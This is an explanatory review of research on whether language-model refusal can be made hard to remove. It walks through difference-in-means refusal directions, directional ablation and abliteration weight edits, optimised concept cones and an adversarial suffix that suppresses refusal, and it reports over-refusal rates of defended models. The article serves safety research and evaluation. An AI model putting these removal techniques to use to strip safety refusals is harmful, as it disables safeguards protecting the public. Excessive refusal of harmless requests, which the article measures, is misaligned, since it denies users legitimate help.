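# Can refusal in language models be made high-dimensional enough to resist removal?

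## What removing refusal means, and four ways to count its dimensions

Refusal is the behaviour by which a chat model declines a request, such as a request for help with fraud. Developers train models to refuse, but when they publish a model's parameters, other people can try to remove the behaviour. Often this takes only a small change. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found in each of 13 chat models one direction in the internal activations whose removal suppressed refusal. Researchers have since asked whether training could spread refusal so widely through a model that nobody could remove it without ruining the model's other abilities, or whether training tends to leave refusal under the control of a few directions whatever the developer intends. The question is difficult partly because the literature uses "dimension" for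 at least four quantities, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training first adjusts a language model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus of text. The resulting base model has not been specifically trained to refuse requests. Refusal comes mostly from a later phase called post-training.

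The change can be seen in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released checkpoints from successive stages of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished Instruct version 3.9%, and the finished Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, 7.6%. The rate did not fall steadily, since the Instruct branch reached 3.0% after its first stage of post-training and rose in the next. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because a base model can also fail to answer by drifting off topic.

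Developers usually train models to refuse in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of refusals to harmful prompts and helpful answers to ordinary ones. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the one marked as better. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, applied both steps to several open models, using prompts in many languages. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B had already gone through its maker's post-training. Before this training, it complied unsafely with 15.9% of harmful test prompts. Fine-tuning cut this to 1.7% but raised refusals of closely matched harmless prompts from 4.5% to 14.1%. Preference optimisation reduced those refusals to 5.3% and left unsafe compliance at 2.0%. Other developers use more elaborate methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)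 describes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

The loss in the basic recipe depends only on the output text. It has no term for where in the model refusal should be represented or how many internal features should represent it, so the optimiser determines both by default. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that the outcome depends on the training data, particularly on how similar the refusals' opening words are.

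### The residual stream, and what publication exposes

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The formulas omit normalisation and token positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the vector has 2,880 entries and passes through 24 layers. Each layer passes information to later layers through this one vector, so anything the early layers compute about a request must be carried in it to affect the reply.

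A direction in this space is a vector of 2,880 numbers with length one, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Much interpretability research, which studies the internals of trained networks, rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as such directions. The refusal direction is the one along which activations for refused and answered requests differ and which also influences whether the model refuses. The definition includes this influence because a direction can separate two groups of prompts without affecting the answer.

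Only someone who can run the model and alter its internals can use this. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can inspect and edit them. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users only exchange text with it. They can still try to talk it out of refusing, but they cannot read or edit the residual stream. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator of a hosted model can also filter inputs, limit the rate of requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, whereas someone who has published weights has unlimited time to work on them offline. OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights of its own open-weight release are out, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

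Removing refusal unlocks only what the model can already do. For this reason, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before release, and its internal advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry and cyber operations. A more capable model might exceed that threshold, and much would then depend on how hard its refusal is to remove. Retraining the weights on harmful examples can also undo refusal, but that method has its own literature and defences, and a model that withstands the edits below may not withstand retraining.

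### One ablation, worked through

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Directional ablation then subtracts from every activation h its component along r̂:

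h' = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

The term r̂ᵀh is the dot product, a single number, and multiplying it by r̂ turns it back into a vector. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations average (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a harmful prompt produces the activation h = (5, 5), its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). A harmless prompt at (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r̂, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). These two prompts differed only along r̂, so no computation on the ablated vectors can distinguish them. A harmless prompt on another subject, at (4, 2), ends up at (1.6, −1.2), so ablation preserves the difference in subject.

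After ablation, the two averages also coincide, at (0.16, −0.12), because r is defined as the difference between them. But the activations for harmful and harmless prompts may still differ in the remaining 2,879 of the space's 2,880 dimensions, for instance in how widely they scatter around those averages. Whether refusal survives therefore depends on whether later layers use any remaining differences, which algebra alone does not determine.

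Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse. The opposite intervention adds r to the activations of a harmless prompt, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga. If the model then refuses, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal.

An attacker can also make ablation permanent by editing the model's weights. Each layer writes to the residual stream through matrices of parameters, and Arditi and colleagues show that removing whatever those matrices would write along r̂ has exactly the same effect as subtracting it at run time. People call this abliteration. The change to each matrix has rank one, meaning that it alters the output along only one direction, however many parameters it changes. Edit rank is the number of independent directions that a weight edit changes, not the number of parameters.

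### Four quantities that share a name

Someone who calls refusal multi-dimensional may mean that several different directions each control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by optimisation and found several. They also found concept cones, which are sets of directions closed under non-negative combination in which every member controls refusal on its own. Counting directions requires a rule for when two are really different, because tilting a working direction very slightly yields another that works. It is not enough for them to be perpendicular. Ablating one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular one unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute with the altered vector and may weaken that component. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore require representational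 independence, which holds when ablating either direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer.

Refusal directions that differ considerably can still control refusal in similar ways. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular), but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

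A different quantity is the spread of the activations that harmful prompts produce. Labunets builds a matrix with one row per harmful prompt, each row being that prompt's activation minus the harmless average, so that the mean of the rows is r itself. The stable rank of this matrix M is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁, the largest, and the other singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. If the values are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 110/100 = 1.1, and the matrix is close to one-dimensional although its ordinary rank is 3. Five equal values give 5.

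Subtracting the mean first can greatly change the stable rank. For example, the four rows (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have a stable rank of 404/400, or 1.01. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), the stable rank is 2. A low value for the uncentred matrix may therefore reflect a long shared r more than low-dimensional variation around it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead measures spread by counting the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, that together account for 80% of the variance. It finds that mistaken refusals of harmless prompts need considerably more components than refusals of harmful ones.

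The spread of activations reflects differences among the prompts at least as much as it reflects the decision to refuse. Harmful requests differ in subject, length and tone, so their activations will fill many dimensions for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the model decides by a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activation's entries compared with a threshold, then only the component along the weights affects the decision, and scatter across a hundred other dimensions doesn't make refusal any harder to remove.

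The count closest to the practical question is the smallest edit rank that removes refusal and leaves the model in working order. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a counterpart for activations, steering dimensionality, as the size of the smallest subspace that reliably controls a behaviour. Control should improve as the subspace grows towards that size and level off beyond it, both for adding the behaviour and for ablating it. They found that refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the Qwen model, three extraction methods each yielded a direction that worked, so refusal had several controlling directions even though its steering dimensionality was one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) concludes more generally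 that a multi-dimensional representation does not by itself show that removal requires multiple directions.

Experiments can set an upper bound on this quantity more easily than a lower bound. If a rank-one edit works, one dimension is enough, but if a rank-five edit fails, a different five directions might still work. Wang and colleagues also studied a different kind of refusal, in which the model is instructed to decline every request, including harmless ones, and found that five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control it. But they built those subspaces with three standard statistical procedures, and a direct search for the best five directions might have worked better.

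### Points of failure and redundancy

The last count is the number of redundant mechanisms. Each can sustain refusal alone, so an attacker must disable all of them. Readers can easily mistake many directions that control refusal for many redundant mechanisms, which makes a weakness look like a strength.

How well refusal resists removal depends on how its parts combine, not just on how many there are. Suppose refusal involves five parts. If the model refuses only when all five work, disabling any one of them ends refusal. If any one working part is enough, the parts are redundant, and the attacker has to disable all five. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of disabling each part, refusal survives with probability (1/2)⁵, about 3%, in the first case and 1 − (1/2)⁵, about 97%, in the second.

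Finding five directions that each end refusal when ablated alone is not evidence that refusal is redundant. If refusal were redundant across those directions, it would survive the ablation of any one of them. The five directions could be separate ways to remove refusal or different descriptions of the same way.

In an intermediate case, a model might refuse whenever at least three of the five parts are active, so an attacker would have to disable three. Similar redundancy may explain a result from Wollschläger and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B. Ablating any one of several representationally independent directions weakened refusal, and ablating more of them together weakened it further, with diminishing returns.

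Redundancy does not guarantee a high edit rank either. Suppose five parts can each trigger refusal alone, but all depend on one upstream signal that marks the request as harmful. An attacker can then erase that signal with a rank-one edit instead of disabling all five parts. The calculation above assumes independence, which does not hold here. To force a rank-five edit, the parts would have to read separate signals that vary enough from prompt to prompt that no set of fewer than five directions captures them all.

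| Arrangement of five parts | Parts that end refusal when disabled alone | Parts an attacker must disable | Smallest edit rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs all five | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one suffices, each reads its own signal | 0 | 5 | up to 5 |
| Any one suffices, all read one shared signal | 0 | 5, or only the signal | 1 |

The table covers the case where each part depends on one direction. It has no column for stable rank because the arrangement does not determine it. Harmful prompts can scatter widely or narrowly in any of the three rows.

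A high edit rank also has a drawback for developers, who sometimes want to correct a model's refusals with a small edit. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) lists three properties that safe alignment should have: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that small targeted edits can correct. None of the three post-training methods compared in the paper achieved all three properties. Making refusal easy to correct conflicts with making it hard to remove, unless something about the edit favours the developer over the attacker.

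### Telling whether refusal is gone

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model complied with after an attack, according to a judge. (Some authors, including Neuwinger and colleagues, also use the term for harmful prompts with no attack.) The judge is usually another language model or a classifier, and its verdict depends on what it checks for. Arditi and colleagues used separate refusal and safety scores. The refusal score checks the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score uses a classifier to check it for harmful material.

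One score is not enough to measure whether an attack has removed refusal, because the attack may have broken the model. If the model outputs gibberish, a phrase detector will count the attack as a success because the reply contains no apology, while a harm classifier will count it as a failure because the reply contains nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues avoid the first error by counting an ablation as successful only if the reply is coherent and does not refuse.

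Tests should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b complied with no more than about half a percent of translated harmful prompts but refused 32% to 45% of the harmless ones, depending on the test set. On one of the sets, Qwen3.5-27B did as well on the harmful prompts and refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones. These over-refusal rates are probably somewhat too high, since human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a score that averages the share of harmful prompts the model declines with the share of harmless ones it answers, so a model that refuses everything gets 50%.

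Retained capability is the last check. Researchers run the edited or defended model on general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and compare it with the original. A multiple-choice score can hold up while ordinary conversation falls apart, however, and for that reason Brugere and colleagues also measure coherence (is the reply well-formed text?) and directness (does it answer the question?). They combine everything into one product:

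(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ MMLU of the undefended model)

Because the middle term of the formula is a minimum, a high coherence score cannot make up for refusing half of all harmless requests. In the benchmark, one defence, which trains a model against perturbations of its activations, reduced harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. Its combined score was 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the same model with no defence. A second defence reached a harm score of 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B with a directness of 0.170, and a third reached 0.011 on Mistral-7B with a coherence of 0.621. A ranking by harm alone would have put all three ahead of defences that kept the model usable. The formula comes from researchers whose own defence scores highest on it, so the separate measurements deserve more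 weight than the combined score.

It also matters whether the model breaks before or after the attack. If the released model works normally and produces gibberish only once someone ablates refusal, the attacker has gained nothing useful, and a developer could fairly call that protection. This is the result a developer would hope for if refusal shared its features with everything else the model does. If the released model was already evasive or incoherent, the defense has made it useless to honest users as well, despite the low harm score. A fair test therefore measures coherence, over-refusal and capability on the defended model as released, then measures coherence and capability again after the attack, along with the rate of harmful answers.

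## Experiments that ablate or add one direction

The single-direction claim rests on experiments by Arditi and colleagues on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal by supervised fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, so a result that held for all 13 models was unlikely to depend on one training method. For each model, the researchers computed many differences in means and chose the one that worked best on a validation set. They then tested it on instructions they had not used to compute or choose it.

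### What one direction did in 13 models

The removal test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten kinds of misuse, including fraud and disinformation. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Ablation reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

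The opposite test added r to the models' activations on 100 everyday requests that they normally answer. The models began to refuse these too, often with invented reasons. Gemma 7B declined to list some present continuous verbs because doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

Ablation had little effect on general ability. Scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, and Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for a cover-up. The direction may therefore also affect how readily a model contradicts the user.

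Arditi and colleagues also studied an attack that changes only the prompt. They found a string of seemingly random text that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing when appended to a harmful request. The string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. This is one string on one model, but it suggests that the direction is part of how the model ordinarily refuses, and that the effect of ablation is not just an artefact of forcing activations into unnatural positions.

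### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, because ablating it stops the model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse. Both claims hold only for the prompts and conditions tested.

A component can pass both tests without containing the whole mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace" through an attention head and a later neuron. The circuit breaks if the words' embeddings, the head or the neuron is disrupted, so all three are necessary. But restoring the neuron's output alone brings the behaviour back, because that output already includes what the embeddings and the head contributed.

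A model could have five detectors for different harmful subjects, such as violence, fraud and malware. Each would read its own direction, but all five would write to one shared direction that the last layers read. Ablating the shared direction would end refusal for every subject, and adding it would make the model refuse any request, as in the experiments. Yet the information about what is harmful would occupy five directions. The experiments therefore show that refusal passes through one direction at some point in the network, but not that it is stored in one. This distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who needs only one edit either way, but it matters to a developer, because training more detectors wouldn't make refusal harder to remove while they all write to the same direction.

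Some evidence suggests that different reasons for refusing lead to such a shared step. Joad and colleagues analysed their 11 categories of refusal with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation as a short list of active features. They found a small core of features shared by all the categories and a long tail specific to particular subjects or styles. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more often, though the size of the increase varied considerably between model families. The knowledge direction led to more replies that cited a lack of knowledge, and the safety direction led to more that cited safety.

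Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the limits of evidence from interventions. An intervention can show that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks.

For Llama 2, the effect of the edit depended heavily on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Without one, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. With the model's default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it complied with only 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The same safety instructions reduced an edited Qwen 7B's compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5%.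 One explanation is that Llama 2 had a second route to refusal, through explicit instructions, which the ablated direction did not fully control. This offers little protection against someone who holds the weights, because they can leave out the system prompt.

### Where zero lies

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". That assumption is wrong in the two-dimensional example from the previous section, where the harmless average was (1, 1) and its component along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) is 1.4. Ablation lowers even an ordinary harmless prompt's component from about 1.4 to 0, a value at which the model may never have operated.

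Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose measuring refusal from a reference point instead. If μ is the harmless average, the degree of refusal in an activation h is

α(h) = r · (h − μ) / ‖r‖²

This is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one. In the example r = (3, 4), so the harmful prompt at (5, 5) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 4) / 25 = 1.12 and the harmless prompt at (2, 1) scores 0.12. A weighted sum of h's entries would be a linear function. This one also has a constant term, −r · μ / ‖r‖², which makes it affine, and the constant is the offset. Removing refusal then means setting α to zero:

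h' = h − α(h) r

The harmful average (4, 5) now moves to (1, 1), which is the harmless average. Plain ablation would have moved both averages to (0.16, −0.12).

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models, using a language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The offset mattered most in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation reduced its output to stray digits and punctuation, while the affine version produced coherent answers. In some of the other models, no method fully controlled refusal. The affine account is still one-dimensional, because the offset changes where refusal begins along the direction without adding another direction.

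### Would more dimensions give more control?

An experiment with one direction cannot show whether two or five would have worked better. Wang and colleagues therefore compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in their two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. They used 50 harmless requests for addition and four sets of 50 requests for ablation: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

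One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests. Ablating it worked even when the prompt also told the model to refuse such requests. In the Qwen model, ablating three or more directions began to make the replies incoherent. The single direction had little effect on refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything, so it controlled only the kind of refusal that safety training had produced.

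In Llama, two of the three extraction methods gave effective control. The third, which subtracts the mean from the harmful-harmless differences before looking for directions, did not, as one would expect if most of the signal lies in the mean difference itself. The experiments used only two models, neither above 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Searches by gradient descent have also found directions that these three methods would miss.

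### Objection: the direction depends on the prompts

Joad and colleagues ablated each of their 11 directions in turn and measured how many previously refused harmful prompts the model then answered. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the most effective direction led the model to answer 14.1% of these prompts, and ablating any of the other ten led it to answer at most 4%. In Qwen 7B, the share ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on the direction. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories raised the share to 81.1% in Gemma, 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama-3 8B.

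These results may look like evidence against a single direction, but a single direction with imperfect estimates would produce the same pattern. Suppose each category's direction is an equal mixture of a shared direction s and a part eᵢ peculiar to that category:

uᵢ = √½ s + √½ eᵢ

Let the eᵢ be perpendicular to s and to one another. Any two of the uᵢ then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. If the refusal signal lies along s, ablating one uᵢ removes only half of it, and the rest may still trigger refusal. Averaging all 11 directions mostly averages out the eᵢ, so ablating the average removes about 92% of the signal.

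Addition hides this problem because a push along any uᵢ also moves the activation along s, and a stronger push makes up for the imperfect alignment. This could explain why all 11 directions worked about equally well when added but so unequally when ablated. Real directions need not have this structure, but the calculation shows that a failed ablation is weak evidence that refusal needs several directions, because the ablated direction may have been a poor estimate.

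Researchers can also sort prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by how harmful they look. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) estimated directions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from prompts sorted this way, then used addition and ablation to check that the directions behaved as expected. Sorting by refusal ties the estimate more closely to refusal, although the two groups of prompts may still differ in subject.

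*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment by Petrov in which contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics yielded no working direction. The usual direction may carry a lot of information about subject matter, or the difference between the matched prompts may have been too small to estimate. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and they describe their result as more an existence proof than a study of how best to find the direction.

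### Objection: ablation damages some models

If refusal shared its direction with other abilities, ablation would harm them. Arditi and colleagues found clear losses in two of their 13 models. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, and lost 2.0 points on MMLU. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on a common-sense test. These losses were much smaller than the collapse of the RWKV model.

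But a better edit can avoid the damage that a crude one does, as the offset did in the RWKV model. Arditi and colleagues also found that subtracting r from every activation in Llama-3 8B suppressed refusal about as well as ablation did, but raised the model's prediction loss on its own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 after ablation. Subtraction moves the activations of harmless prompts as far as those of harmful ones. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the harmless average from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), well away from both groups.

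Damage is therefore evidence that refusal is entangled with other abilities only if the edit keeps activations in a region where the model normally works. However, Marshall and colleagues measured refusal but not benchmark performance, so we don't know whether the offset would have prevented Qwen 7B's loss in mathematics.

### Objection: the score counts apologies

Arditi and colleagues' refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if any of 12 stock phrases appears anywhere in it. This can miss replies that don't comply and count some that do as refusals. When a prompt demanded proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. That reply contains nothing harmful, but it doesn't count as a refusal because it has none of the phrases. The edited Qwen 72B opened one reply by saying that it could not help and then helped anyway, which the score counts as a refusal.

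*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* collects evidence on how serious such errors are. In one study, phrase matching agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). WildGuard, an automatic classifier, reached 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges reached about 0.81. In another study, phrase matching stayed within 5.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge on six unmodified models. Large errors may therefore arise mainly after a model is edited, when the score matters most.

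The main finding also holds under measures other than phrase matching. The safety classifier showed a large change in Llama-3 8B. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, and Wang and colleagues used a judge that also checked coherence. Both found that ablating one direction could remove most safety refusals. The edited Llama-3 8B still repeated a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so ablation does not merely prevent the model from producing such phrases.

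Compliance scores do not measure how useful the answers are. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment in which removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

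## Experiments that search for several independent directions

A difference in means yields one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so experiments that start from it can miss other directions that control refusal just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified what a refusal direction should do, then searched for directions that did it in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

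### Defining a direction by what it does

Their definition has two conditions. Under monotonic scaling, adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model steadily more likely to refuse, and subtracting more makes it less likely. Under surgical ablation, removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The researchers turned both conditions into a loss and adjusted a randomly chosen direction by gradient descent until it met them. The loss penalises side effects throughout the search, whereas with a difference in means they are considered only when someone chooses among the candidate directions.

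A single direction found this way removed refusal about as well as the difference in means did, with attack success rates of 80.3% and 79.7% in Llama-3 8B. But it did less damage to other abilities. Ablating the difference in means lowered that model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 55.5, while ablating the optimised direction left it at 58.2. On TruthfulQA, where the difference in means had done the most harm, the losses shrank by 40% on average across the models. Some of the apparent entanglement between refusal and other abilities therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

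### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets both conditions. They describe such a region by N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N, called its basis, and the combinations of them that use no negative coefficients:

R_N = { λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 }, leaving out the zero vector

With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane.

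Excluding negative coefficients matters for ablation as well as for addition. If a harmful prompt's activation is (3, 3), ablating the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂ removes the whole activation, but ablating the direction of b₁ − b₂ removes nothing, because the activation has no component along (1, −1). A cone that allowed negative coefficients would therefore contain directions whose ablation has no effect on this prompt.

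A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers tested a sample. They drew 256 directions spread evenly over the cone, ablated each in turn and recorded the attack success rate. This shows how well a typical direction works but can miss rare failures. If 1% of the directions in a cone failed, a sample of 256 would miss all of them about 8% of the time. The researchers chose a basis in which every basis vector worked if they found one, and otherwise kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best. Some of the reported cones may therefore fall short of the strict definition at their edges.

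The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, but larger cones were less reliable. In the Qwen 2.5 family, more of the sampled directions had low success rates as dimensions were added, especially in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more distinct directions. The stream has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nearly all directions, even in the larger cones, still induced refusal when added to harmless prompts. This fits the earlier observation that adding a large amount of a direction can make up for its poor alignment.

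In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also drew several directions from a cone and counted a prompt as answered if ablating any one of them worked. The share of prompts answered rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't support a larger cone. With only a few tries per prompt, ablating different directions from the four-dimensional cone did better than ablating one direction and randomly sampling several replies, which suggests that different directions work on somewhat different prompts. With many tries, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

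### How one readout can produce a large cone

A five-dimensional cone does not require a five-dimensional decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever a single score, w · h, exceeds a threshold t, where w is a unit vector at the same angle to all N basis vectors of a cone. Suppose also that a harmful prompt's activation, as far as it lies within the cone's dimensions, points along w and has score s. Ablating a direction r̂ whose cosine similarity with w is c then leaves a score of

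s(1 − c²)

Ablating w removes the whole score. Ablating a basis vector removes a fraction c² = 1/N of it, which is half in a two-dimensional cone and a fifth in a five-dimensional one. Ablating any single direction in the cone ends refusal as long as s(1 − 1/N) is below t.

| Cone dimension | Average share of the score removed | Smallest share removed | Every direction ends refusal if the score is below |
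|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 2.00 × threshold |
| 3 | 76% | 33% | 1.50 × threshold |
| 4 | 73% | 25% | 1.33 × threshold |
| 5 | 71% | 20% | 1.25 × threshold |

In this idealised model, a typical direction loses little of its effect as the cone grows, but the worst directions lose most of theirs. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern, with the clearest drop at the lower end of the success rates. We would therefore expect larger cones to weaken if refusal had a one-dimensional readout and the cone's other directions partly overlapped with it. The calculation leaves out everything later layers do, and it doesn't explain why larger models support larger cones. It does show that a cone's dimension is not a lower bound on the dimension of the decision, let alone on the rank of the edit needed to remove refusal.

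### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If all the directions in a cone act through one readout, they are different descriptions of the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along v and 1 along a perpendicular direction r, and the next layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r. In the unedited model, the component along r rises to 3. Ablating v does not immediately change the component along r, but it then stays at 1 after the next layer, so the ablation reduces its later strength by two thirds.

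Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then ablated each direction separately and measured how strongly the activations expressed the other. Ablating either direction weakened the expression of the other in later layers.

Representational independence, the stricter criterion, rules this out. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered, the activation x satisfies

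cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x after ablating λ, μ)

The cosine measures how much of the activation lies along a direction. In the example above, the first equation would fail with λ = r and μ = v. Exact equality is an ideal, so the search penalised departures from it instead of forbidding them.

With this penalty, the researchers looked for a refusal direction independent of the difference in means, then for another independent of both, and so on, and found several. Ablating any of them removed refusal clearly more often than ablating a random direction, but those found later were less effective. The decline could come from a shortage of independent directions in the model, but it could also come from the search, which gets harder with each new constraint.

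A direction found by optimisation might lie in a part of activation space that no text reaches. To test this, the researchers optimised strings that, when appended to harmful prompts, would lower the expression of the first independent direction. The strings lowered it considerably, which shows that text input can affect this direction. They also led the model to comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

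### Points of failure or backups

Each direction in a refusal cone ends refusal when ablated alone, so a larger cone gives an attacker more rank-one edits to choose from. In the two-dimensional example, ablating b₁ moves the prompt at (3, 3) to (0, 3), ablating b₂ moves it to (3, 0), and the model has to comply in both cases. Wollschläger and colleagues do not claim that the number of directions makes refusal hard to remove.

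The search could not have found a pure backup mechanism for refusal. When two mechanisms are redundant, ablating one leaves refusal intact, so a direction that controls only that one scores badly and the optimiser moves away from it. Finding backups would require searching for sets of directions that end refusal when ablated together but not when ablated individually.

The representationally independent directions strengthen the argument. Ablating one of them leaves the difference in means as strongly expressed as before, yet the model now answers some harmful prompts, so the difference-in-means component was not enough to sustain refusal on those prompts. Two directions that don't affect each other can still both be inputs to a later step that requires both. Representational independence doesn't test for such a step, because it only measures the directions' effects on each other.

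The joint ablations in Gemma 2 2B are still some evidence for partial redundancy, since the attack success rate rose with each added direction. With four or more independent directions, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions are probably not just repeated estimates of a single direction.

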